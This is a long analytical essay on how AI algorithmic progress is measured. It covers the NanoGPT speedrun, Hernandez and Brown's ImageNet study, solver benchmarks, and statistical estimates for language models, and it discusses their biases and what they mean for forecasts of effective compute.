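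The studies also seem to disagree about whether progress is smooth. Sherry and Thompson found rare, large jumps, while Grace and Bixby found fairly smooth curves. Much of the difference probably comes from what they plotted. A single algorithm family improves only when somebody finds a better algorithm, whereas results on a benchmark of 1,892 problems average many small and large improvements.

### Speedruns for language models

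The best-known fixed-target contest for language models is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which anyone may try to train a small model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has to reach an error of 3.28 in predicting held-out web text. Entrants started from a script for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) report in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that the record fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to less than three by May 2025. A year later the record was 81.2 seconds, set by djdumpling and two classmates at Yale (djdumpling 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). This is a 33-fold speedup in two years, or 5.8× a year.

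The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes.

The speedrun's rate is more than three times the rate for image classifiers, but it measures time, which can fall without any reduction in FLOP. One record came entirely from a new version of PyTorch. In *Aster* (2026), an AI research system cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chips. Neither gain would have shown up in Hernandez and Brown's FLOP count. FLOP can also fall without saving time. When djdumpling varied the length of the text passages during training, each step got faster, but the software had to recompile at every change of length, which took more time than the faster steps saved.

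The record of 81.2 seconds shows the trade-off entrants face between speed and error. On the group's test machine, the existing script took 80.4 seconds and 1,440 training steps. Cutting 30 steps saved 1.6 seconds but raised the error to 3.283, just over the limit. The group then added a small adjustable correction to the model's attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another. This added 1.1 seconds but lowered the error enough to make the shorter run valid, for a net saving of about half a second. The error varied by about 0.0014 between identical runs, roughly the margin by which the new script passed, so the group needed ten runs to confirm the result.

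*Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do research, separates these effects by holding one contest on training time and another on the number of training steps. Both have the same cap on FLOP per token (a word or part of a word). Better low-level code can shorten training time but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

Very fast runs can also be hard to time accurately. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in a similar contest for models that learn from databases, the time to reach the target fell from over 41 minutes to about five. The winning model was already far past the target at the first scheduled check, after 100 steps, so it must have reached the target at some unknown earlier point. The check itself took up 60% of the recorded time.

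It is harder to know how far speedrun gains apply to large models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the NanoGPT records to estimate algorithmic progress but cautions that they miss gains that depend on scale, and that entrants tailor their methods to the benchmark. Some of the methods carry over. Muon, a procedure for updating a model's parameters that came out of the contest, has since helped train much larger language models. Speedruns can also understate a method's value, since a good method may fail in a short run. Several alternatives to Muon that djdumpling tried needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the entire speedrun.

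A target closer to a usable model is the performance of the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the original NanoGPT code, estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it in 2019. In January 2026 he could beat its average score on 22 tests for about $73, a 600-fold reduction in cost, or around 2.5× a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). By March the cost had fallen to $48, according to the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025).

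Part of this saving comes from hardware. OpenAI rented 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week at $8 an hour each, while the March run used eight H100s for two hours at about $3 an hour each. The total processor-hours fell 333-fold, and the hourly price fell 2.7-fold. But an H100 is much faster than a TPU v3, so the 333-fold drop overstates the gain from algorithms alone.

The entries since January 2026 are easier to interpret because they all ran on the same type of machine. Training time fell from 3.04 to 2.02 hours in about five weeks, and switching to a better dataset accounted for three-quarters of that gain on a log scale. None of the 44-fold gain on ImageNet came from better data, because every classifier trained on the same images.

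## What a lower-bound estimate of algorithmic gains can support

The 25-fold and 44-fold gains on ImageNet both start from AlexNet, so they count only the progress that came after it. Hernandez and Brown thought that this and several smaller omissions made their figures too low. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the 25-fold figure was "more like a floor", and that in some cases it could be too low by a factor of 100 or 1,000. A lower-bound estimate can show that algorithms matter even when nobody knows the true figure. It is much less useful for predicting dates, and it is a lower bound only if any errors that inflate it are small.

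### Gains that the figures leave out

No system before AlexNet had reached its accuracy on ImageNet, and nobody knows how much compute an earlier method would have needed to do so. The study therefore in effect counts AlexNet's own advance as a factor of 1, meaning no gain. The same thing happens whenever a new method makes something possible for the first time. For example, Hernandez and Brown guess that a scaled-up version of DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go at AlphaGo's level.

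OpenAI compares AI progress to the "tick-tock" cycle of chipmakers. A new capability first requires a lot of compute (the tick), and refinements then reduce the compute needed to achieve it (the tock). The ImageNet figures measure only this reduction.

Hernandez and Brown also argue from an extreme case. Far enough back, the only available method for many problems was to try every possibility, and the gains over that method are astronomical. One problem Sherry and Thompson studied is how to arrange items in a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. If that means 2^n steps for n items, 100 items need about 10^30 steps. Two methods published in 1971 need roughly n³ and n log n steps, or about a million and under a thousand for 100 items. The example supports the view that efficiency often improves faster before a capability appears than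 afterwards, but it doesn't show that the missing factor for 2012 to 2018 is 100, or any other particular number.

Both the 300,000-fold growth in compute and the efficiency gain are measured from AlexNet, so anyone counting AlexNet's own advance should start both trends earlier, but Seq2Seq (2014) and AlphaGo (2016) fall within the period.

The other omissions are smaller. AlexNet's developers tuned it for the accuracy it reached, while the developers of later models tuned theirs for higher accuracy at the end of training. Hernandez and Brown did little to tune the later models to reach AlexNet's accuracy efficiently, and Hernandez said in the interview that nobody else had tried to either. Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet also started training from better initial values than the original, which made AlexNet look more efficient than it was.

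Finally, Hernandez and Brown list lower-precision arithmetic and better use of chips. Both make training cheaper without reducing the number of operations. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates their effect from the cost of training the largest GPT-2, which fell 74-fold, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 11 and fewer operations a factor of about 3, which leaves a factor of roughly 2.25 for everything else. The inputs could be off by a factor of four, so the remainder might be negligible or quite large. In the NanoGPT speedrun, these gains amounted to a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026.

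These gains belong in the algorithmic factor if it is used to estimate how much cheaper training has become. But multiplying the factor of 25 by the growth in compute would count them twice, because a chip that runs faster at low precision or spends less time idle performs more operations, and training compute already includes those operations.

### Censoring in the solver benchmark

The solver benchmark behind the 500,000-fold gain shows how hard it is to measure progress on problems that old methods can't solve. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) recorded a solving time of 30,000 seconds for any CPLEX run that reached that time limit. Statisticians call such times censored, because the true values are known only to lie beyond the limit. If an old version would have needed a year for a problem that a new version solves in 30 seconds, the true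 speedup is about 1,000,000-fold, but the recorded speedup is 1,000-fold.

Such cases were the majority for the oldest versions. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a test on 1,852 problems with the same limit. The 1991 version of CPLEX solved 15% of them, and the 2007 version solved 67%.

Bixby compared each version only with the next one, left out problems that neither could solve, and multiplied the average speedups to get 29,000 for CPLEX. Gurobi, a rival solver, was about as fast at its launch in 2009 as the last CPLEX version in the test, and later releases made it 16.2 times faster, for a total speedup of about 470,000. Yet a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions, which Koch and colleagues also cite, gave an average speedup of only 68. The time limit in a direct comparison caps the measured speedup on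 each problem over the full 16 years, while Bixby's method applies that cap to each step separately. However, each of Bixby's steps averages over a different set of problems, so the product need not match the speedup on any fixed set.

Koch and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their test. Of 240 problems, 149 were too hard for any solver from around 2001 to finish within 24 hours, even on a modern computer. If they had recorded the time limit as the solving time for these problems, the overall speedup would have been 37-fold with a limit of one hour and 335-fold with a limit of 24 hours. The solvers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of time limit.

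The study found that the new solvers were about 50 times as fast on problems that both generations could solve, and that 62% of the problems could be solved only by the new ones. The 50-fold figure may still be too high in one respect, because developers had tuned the new solvers on public benchmarks, including some of the problems in the test.

The ImageNet study gives no value for methods older than AlexNet, not even a capped one, because Hernandez and Brown measured progress only from the point when AlexNet had demonstrated the capability. They suggest filling this gap by fitting scaling laws to old methods and extrapolating to the compute those methods would have needed. This works only if the old method keeps improving with more compute. Hernandez said in the interview that some systems "fall off a cliff" when scaled up, and then no amount of compute is enough.

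### Reasons the figures may be too high

AlexNet's long training run was one of two choices in the experiment that made the gain look larger. Stopping that run at epoch 62 would have cut the 44-fold gain to 30-fold and the 25-fold gain to 17-fold.

The other is the learning rate. Hernandez and Brown lowered it smoothly for every model they retrained except AlexNet, which kept the original stepped schedule. ShuffleNet v2, the model behind the 25-fold gain, needed 20 epochs under the smooth schedule. If it was one of the many models that had passed the target at epoch 31 under the stepped schedule, its gain there would have been 16-fold. Both corrections together would reduce the 25 to about 11. (The 44 avoids the second correction, because EfficientNet's developers supplied its epoch count from their own training.)

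So even for image classification, the 25-fold estimate is a lower bound only if the omitted gains outweigh these two effects. A later estimate for ImageNet gives some support to the idea that they do. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that algorithmic progress doubled effective compute every 9 months, rather than every 16, which would be a gain of about 260-fold over six years. But the 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months corresponds to gains from 7-fold to more than a million-fold, so 25-fold is well within it.

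The study counts only the final training run of each model, which could also bias the estimate, though in no clear direction. EfficientNet's developers used an automated search to find its design, and the factor of 44 doesn't include the compute for that search. But some newer methods train reliably under a wide range of settings, so they lead to fewer failed runs, and the study doesn't count that reduction in compute either.

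### One task and AI in general

The more serious objection is that a gain of at least 25-fold in image classification doesn't directly measure gains on other tasks. If one task gains 25-fold and another gains nothing, the average gain is only 5-fold (the geometric mean, √25). The 25-fold figure is a lower bound for AI in general only if image classification has improved no faster than the typical task.

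In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" gains from faster processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson point out that the evidence came only from linear solvers. In their own survey, almost half of the algorithm families had hardly improved.

Hernandez and Brown studied only a few heavily funded problems. They acknowledge that such problems may be the ones where researchers are already succeeding, rather than the ones that matter most, and that algorithmic progress is partly specific to each domain.

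Still, they considered this a smaller problem than the missing capabilities. They were interested in tasks near the largest scale of training, where the other evidence pointed to faster progress than in vision. Translation had gained 61-fold in three years. The gains in Go and Dota were measured over such short periods that further gains of 3-fold and 5-fold, respectively, over five years would have been enough to overtake the rate for images. This is a fair argument for treating the factor of 25 as a floor for heavily funded tasks, since the sample was selected from tasks of that kind. It doesn't extend to tasks that have received little investment or have improved little despite it.

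Model size matters as well as the task. At small scales, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain.

### What follows from a floor

A lower-bound estimate can justify including a factor in a forecast, but not leaving it out. Suppose a forecaster includes any factor that changes effective compute more than tenfold over six years. If the gain from algorithms was at least 25-fold, it belongs in the model, whether the true figure is 25 or 25,000. If the lower bound were 2, the forecaster couldn't tell from it whether to include the gain, because the true figure could still be 2,000.

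The 25-fold estimate also can't show that compute contributed more than algorithms. Because it is a lower bound, algorithms account for at least 20% of the combined gain on a log scale, and the ratio of compute's contribution to theirs is at most four to one.

Multiplying the 25 by the 100 they suggested for new capabilities gives 2,500. The log share of algorithms rises from 20% to 38%:

log 2,500 / (log 2,500 + log 300,000) = 3.40 / (3.40 + 5.48) = 38%

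A hundredfold correction thus less than doubles the share.

The next table shows how the choice of figure affects the share and a forecast. The last column assumes that the average yearly rate from 2012 to 2018 continues and that training compute grows 5× a year.

| Algorithmic gain, 2012–2018 | Where it comes from | Log share | Years to a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Both downward corrections | 16% | 3.4 |
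| 25 | Hernandez and Brown's figure | 20% | 3.2 |
| 260 | Erdil and Besiroglu's rate | 31% | 2.7 |
| 2,500 | 100× for new capabilities | 38% | 2.4 |
| 25,000 | 1,000× for new capabilities | 45% | 2.1 |

If the true gain was 2,500, a forecaster who used 25 as a best guess would overestimate the time to reach every threshold by about 36%. That error is under a year for a 1,000-fold gain, but it grows in proportion to the time needed. The last two rows are also based on the assumption that breakthroughs of the kind that produced AlphaGo keep coming at the same pace, which nobody has measured.

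Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI originally had a median of around 2050. Epoch AI reports the argument that this was perhaps more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays a similar finding about annual growth in effective compute. Cotra had lowered her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, partly because developers tune their models to benchmarks. Her concern was reasonable, but correcting for one bias can make an estimate worse if larger biases point the other way.

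A low estimate of algorithmic progress makes a forecast too late if everything else in the forecast is right. Underestimating the effective compute a capability requires would partly offset that error, while using an upper bound for the requirement would add to it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* adjusted for such an upper bound by reducing the log-scale distance between 10^25 FLOP and every requirement in its distribution to five-sevenths of the original. A requirement of 10^32 FLOP, for example, became 10^30.

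### From a floor to a distribution

A forecaster who needs a best guess can start from the lower bound and correct it for each known error. The forecaster gives each correction a range of multipliers and includes corrections that lower the estimate. The ranges below are illustrative. Some rest on measurements and others are little more than guesses.

| Source of error | Multiplies the 25 by | Basis for the range |
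|---|---|---|
| New capabilities not counted | 1 to 1,000 | Hernandez and Brown's guesses |
| Later models not tuned for the target | 1 to 2 | Effect of resizing ResNet-50 |
| Improved copy of AlexNet | 1 to 1.5 | Guess |
| AlexNet's long training run | 0.69 to 1 | 62 epochs instead of 90 |
| Smooth learning rate for later models only | 0.65 to 1 | 20 epochs instead of 31 |
| Other tasks differ from image classification | 0.1 to 2.4 | From a 2.5-fold gain up to translation's 61-fold |

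We can combine the ranges by treating each as an 80% interval on a log scale and assuming that the errors are independent. The middle of each range is then the geometric mean of its ends, which is about 32 for new capabilities and 0.49 for other tasks. Multiplying the 25 by all six middle values gives about 450. The log widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the 80% interval runs from about 10 to 21,000. On these assumptions, algorithms' log share is 33%, with a range from 15% to 44%.

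Without the first row, which covers new capabilities, the middle estimate falls from 450 to 14 and the interval becomes 3 to 75. Together, the remaining corrections make the estimate of 25 look slightly too high. The case for calling it conservative therefore depends almost entirely on new capabilities, the omission with the least data. A forecaster who wants a better estimate should work on that row before refining the others.

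Epoch AI's interactive model used a similar correction to apply a rate from one domain to another. It started with Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (about 2.5×) a year, and multiplied the 0.4 by a factor for the difference between vision and potentially transformative models. The factor came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, with an 80% interval of roughly 0.35 to 1.24. The median was about two-thirds, which lowers the rate to 1.8× a year, so the staff evidently expected slower progress outside vision. Ho's later estimate for language models was 2.8× a year, which is slightly faster than the vision rate but implies a factor within the poll's interval.

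According to Epoch AI, no recent estimate for language models fully captures improvements in post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute involved. Benchmark tuning, by contrast, can make the estimates too high, since a developer can raise a test score without improving the model's real work as much.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also inflate the estimates. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. This apparent 33-fold efficiency gain leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Gains of this kind reduce the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but do little to create new ones. A rate that includes them may overstate progress at the frontier, even though it leaves out the advances that made each capability possible.

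MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, measures this kind of progress directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell 16-fold a year by the median across levels, and about 60-fold a year by a subjectively weighted average. In the online discussion of the paper, one participant expected a gap in the data to make the result too low, while another gave several reasons it might be too high. MIRI forecasts 20× for the following year, close to the bottom of the measured range, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

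## Separating the two contributions in data on published models

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic gains by retraining old image classifiers. Few people can afford to do the same with large language models, and developers seldom publish everything needed to reproduce one. Most estimates for language models therefore come from records of existing models, including their release dates, training compute and performance. Researchers then estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods, which is hard because compute grew as methods improved.

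### A scaling law with a date in it

The best-known method comes from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2022 study of image classifiers. In 2024 they joined Ho and six others in applying it to language models. The team gathered test results for more than 400 models and had enough information to use 231 of them, which date from 2012 to 2023. Each test measures how well a model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles or newspaper text.

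They started from a scaling law that DeepMind had published in 2022, in which a model's error depends on its number of parameters and the amount of text in its training. They then let both quantities count for more as time passes:

L = E + P / (N × e^(gt))^α + Q / (D × e^(ht))^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| L | Error in predicting the next word | Measured |
| N, D | Number of parameters, amount of training text | Recorded for each model |
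| t | Years since a reference date | Recorded for each model |
| E | Error that remains however large the model and its data | Set to 0 |
| P, Q | Constants for the errors due to limited size and limited data | Different for each test |
| α, β | How quickly error falls as size and data increase | 0.068, 0.040 |
| g, h | Yearly growth rates of effective size and effective data | 0.06, 0.90 |

The product N × e^(gt) is the effective model size, and D × e^(ht) is the effective amount of data. With these values, a parameter is worth 6% more each year and a word of training text about 2.5 times as much. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, 0.96 a year. Effective compute therefore multiplies by 2.6 each year, and the compute requirement halves every 8.7 months. The study's headline figure is 8.4 months (2.7× a year), the median from fits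 to many resampled versions of the data.

The total is more certain than its two parts. Neither g nor h differs significantly from zero on its own, because resampled fits with a high value of one tended to have a low value of the other. The data therefore cannot show whether newer methods made better use of parameters or of text.

A simpler approach is to pick one level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it, but the measured halving time depends on the level. When the team tried this, the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a larger model from 2019, halved every 14.9 months. Hernandez and Brown had found nearly the same rate at two levels of accuracy on ImageNet. But in Erdil and Besiroglu's data on image classifiers, the halving time could differ tenfold between levels, as Ho explains in *Challenges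 around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). A fitted scaling law averages over the levels, but it needs a lot of data and its accuracy depends on the assumed equation.

### The interval and the 22,000-fold total

Three different intervals are in circulation for the 2024 estimate:

| Halving time | Gain per year | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 to 14.3 months | 1.8× to 6.3× | The team's preferred equation |
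| 1.5 to 17.6 months | 1.6× to 256× | The ten best-performing equations together |
| 2 to 22 months | 1.5× to 64× | A later calculation with updated data |

People usually round the first interval to 5 to 14 months. It matches the range of 2× to 6× a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The last interval comes from Epoch AI's 2026 article, which kept the original central estimate of about 3× a year.

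The slow ends of these intervals are close together, but the fast ends are far apart because the rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in error divided by the effect of extra compute or data. When the estimated effect is close to zero, the rate becomes very large.

Ho and his co-authors extended their trend over 2014 to 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The total is also extremely sensitive to the rate. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold, and the two ends of its interval give 190-fold and 17 million-fold. The team also warned that some gains depend on the scale of training, which makes such a long extrapolation risky.

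Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. On a log scale, compute contributed 58% of the combined growth and algorithms 42%. Algorithms' share would be 27% at the low end of the interval (a 190-fold gain) and 55% at the high end (a 17 million-fold gain), so compute contributed more under the central estimate but not across the whole interval.

The team reached the same conclusion with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have improved. By this measure, 60 to 95% of the improvement in prediction came from more compute and data, and 5 to 40% from algorithms. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement between two leading models of 2012 and 2016, but only 7% between a Transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. The team attributes this drop to faster growth in compute from around 2018, since they found no sign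 that algorithmic progress had slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier estimated a higher share for algorithms in image classifiers, 25 to 70%. However, the Shapley values are calculated from the same fitted equations as the growth rates, so any error in how those equations separate the contributions affects both.

### Why the fit can credit the wrong factor

Suppose that the leading developer trains one model a year, with these results:

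| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^22 | 20 |
| 1 | 10^23 | 35 |
| 2 | 10^24 | 50 |
| 3 | 10^25 | 65 |

In this example, compute grows tenfold a year and the score rises by 15 points a year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points and each year of better methods adds 5, then a year of better methods is worth half of a tenfold increase in compute, and algorithmic efficiency grows 10^(5/10), or 3.2×, a year. But the scores fit just as well if compute adds 5 points and methods add 10, which would mean efficiency grows 100× a year. They also fit if compute adds all 15 points and methods have not improved at all. Adding more models would not show which split is correct if their compute and scores followed the same trends.

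A model that breaks the pattern would help. Suppose that the 3.2× is correct and that a small laboratory trains a model with only 10^23 FLOP in year 3. If its methods are as good as the leader's, the model scores 45. A researcher who fits all five scores then gets the right answer. The small laboratory's methods may, however, be a year behind the leader's or a year ahead:

| Small laboratory's methods | Its score | Points credited to a tenfold increase in compute | Points credited to a year of better methods | Estimated gain per year |
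|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the leader's | 45 | 10 | 5 | 3.2× |
| A year behind | 40 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.6× |
| A year ahead | 50 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10× |

In every row the fit matches all five scores exactly, so the researcher would see no sign of a mistake.

In real data, too, compute and algorithms have improved together, and Epoch AI acknowledged when it published the 2024 study that this made their contributions hard to separate. The study's equation also makes the quality of methods depend only on the date, but *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that quality differs between laboratories. Whitfill adds a term ε for how far a laboratory is ahead of or behind the average, which changes effective data to D × e^(ht + ε).

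The direction of the error depends on how ε varies with the size of the training run. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, perhaps because they are rich, the fit attributes to data some of the gains from methods, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. But a laboratory with much better methods can also release the leading model without an especially large run. If that is the usual case, the estimate is too high.

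To see how much this could matter, Whitfill simulated scores for the dates and dataset sizes in the 2024 study, setting the true improvement in data efficiency at 45% a year. The fitted estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much laboratories differ.

Developers appear to differ a lot in how efficiently they use compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability varied by up to 61-fold because of developers' own technology. It also reports that progress shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold.

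Whitfill also roughly estimated the actual error. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gives 0.04. Since the estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, the true exponential growth rate could be about a ninth of the estimate. A gain of 2.7× a year would become about 12% a year, and the compute requirement would halve about every six years instead of every eight months.

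Whitfill called this a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 team's explanation is that most of their models fall within a range of compute where a steep scaling law and a shallow one are hard to tell apart. A rate as low as 12% a year is also hard to reconcile with the team's direct comparisons, which do not use β and gave halving times of 6 to 15 months. Still, Ho wrote in 2026 that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

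### Estimates from model families

One remedy is to measure the effect of compute within families of models that share the same methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

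where k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Once they had subtracted the effect of compute, the b of leading models rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as a growth in compute of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 gave an estimate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gave 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to exclude it. With only four models in each family, they could not narrow the range much.

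They also tried other methods on much the same data. Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7× a year, which they expected to be too low because the slope then includes some of the effect of better methods. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20×, but this method is the most exposed to the problem in the invented example. Tracking the least compute needed for each level of capability gave a median of 10×, with a range of 2× to 400×. Such comparisons can mislead badly over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, a rate that would compound to a 244-million-fold gain over a year.

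Whitfill and colleagues also relied on model families, but measured capability by METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3× a year. At their slope of 0.45, this requires effective compute to grow about 14× a year. If training compute grew about 4× a year, algorithms contributed the remaining 3.5×, which is their estimate. If training compute grew 5× a year, algorithms contributed only about 2.7×.

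*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left over after accounting for increases in capital and labour. Any mistake in measuring compute or its effect ends up in the residual and looks like a change in algorithmic progress.

Aaron Scher at MIRI made his estimate without assuming a value for the effect of compute, but the trends for his 12 capability levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. One critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were responsible for the high average, since both had used a lot of compute for their capabilities. The critic withdrew the claim after Scher excluded the two models and found that the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× while the median stayed at 16×.

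| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 (images) | Scaling law that shifts with time | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Ho, 2024 | Scaling law that shifts with time | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%), later 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Effect of compute from Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon, effect of compute from two families | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
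| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute for each capability level | 16× (median), 60× (weighted) | 2× to 200× (80%), around a forecast of 20× |
| Ho in Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The 80% intervals in the last two rows are personal judgements, and they would be wider at the 95% level that the statistical studies use. MIRI's figures are also for catching up with known capabilities, which can be faster than progress at the frontier.

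### Whether the estimates agree

Several published figures lie close to 3× a year, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes that they confirm one another. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that three figures, with halving times of about eight, six and seven and a half months, measure different things.

The eight-month figure is the 2024 estimate for training. Byrnes thinks much of this rate reflects older innovations that help more at larger scale. The six-month figure comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4× a year. Amodei's figure includes gains from running models more efficiently on their hardware, so Byrnes suspects it counts some of the growth in compute twice. Byrnes is tentative about this because he has never trained a large language model and Amodei has long experience of it.

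The last figure, seven and a half months, is for the cost of using a model, not training it. Byrnes attributes most of that decline to distillation from ever better large models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the same decline at 3.2× a year after adjusting for hardware, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 6.8×. The paper treats the similarity between this rate and the training rate as agreement and pools the two rates. If Byrnes is right about distillation, the similarity is mostly a coincidence.

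Byrnes roughly breaks down the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. The annual rate of progress depends on which of these factors the definition includes. Over seven years, learning algorithms alone would give 1.3× a year, learning algorithms and better data together 1.7×, and all four factors 2.5×. The factors are guesses, but any split of this kind would produce several defensible rates.

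Ho draws a more favourable conclusion from the literature. He doubts that such different approaches would all point to rapid progress by chance, and he also cites a simpler comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimated an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute in other GPT models. The comparison would overstate progress if OpenAI trained the newer model on the outputs of a larger one.

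Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading laboratories report scores with benchmarks on which they do not. Models did better on the reported benchmarks by 0.12 units, or less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning to particular tests is therefore unlikely to explain most of the measured gain.

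A gain of several-fold a year in methods and data combined therefore remains likely, though no single study establishes it. The evidence is too weak to choose between 3× and 10×, a difference that compounds to more than 400-fold over five years. Ho prefers 10× partly because he tries to include post-training, which the 2024 study leaves out and for which there is little evidence. Anthropic has informally estimated a gain of 3× a year from post-training alone, but without explaining the figure. The roughly tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to the first reasoning models is a one-off gain, not a yearly rate.

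The later studies use the scores of finished models, which include some gains from post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training. If a developer used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, leaving it out would double the apparent efficiency gain. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in his data, though Grok 4 used far more. Reasoning models also use extra compute each time they answer a question. Training compute doesn't include this, so some of the apparent improvement in training comes from more computation at the time of use.

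## When the size of an algorithmic gain depends on compute

Some of the most important algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they save a larger fraction of the compute in larger training runs. Most estimates of algorithmic progress, however, describe a gain by a single number, as if it were the same in every run. As training runs grow, scale-dependent improvements become more valuable even if nobody changes them. Researchers who measure progress from published models then credit the extra gain to algorithms, although it would not have appeared without more compute.

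### Scaling curves with different slopes

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its exponent sets the slope. The product A × C is based on the assumption that the old and new methods have parallel lines, so that one number, A, describes the gain at every scale. If the new line is steeper, the horizontal distance between the two lines grows with compute.

Suppose the old method has an error of aC^(−α) and the new one an error of a′C^(−α′). (Researchers first subtract the error that would remain however much compute a developer used.) The effective compute E of a run that uses the new method is the compute at which the old method would have the same error:

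aE^(−α) = a′C^(−α′)

E = (a/a′)^(1/α) × C^(α′/α)

Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

E/C = (a/a′)^(1/α) × C^(α′/α − 1)

With equal exponents, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If α′ is larger than α, the gain rises with compute. In an invented example, the exponents are 0.06 and 0.09, and the two methods are equally good at 10^14 FLOP:

| Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Compute the old method would need | Gain |
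|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^11 | 0.1 |
| 10^14 | 10^14 | 1 |
| 10^16 | 10^17 | 10 |
| 10^20 | 10^23 | 1,000 |
| 10^24 | 10^29 | 100,000 |

A developer who tried the new method at 10^12 FLOP would be right to reject it at that scale, and one who tried it at 10^16 FLOP would be right to report a tenfold gain. The compute figure quoted for a gain also depends on which method's compute is meant, since the gain of 1,000 corresponds to a run of 10^20 FLOP with the new method or 10^23 FLOP with the old one.

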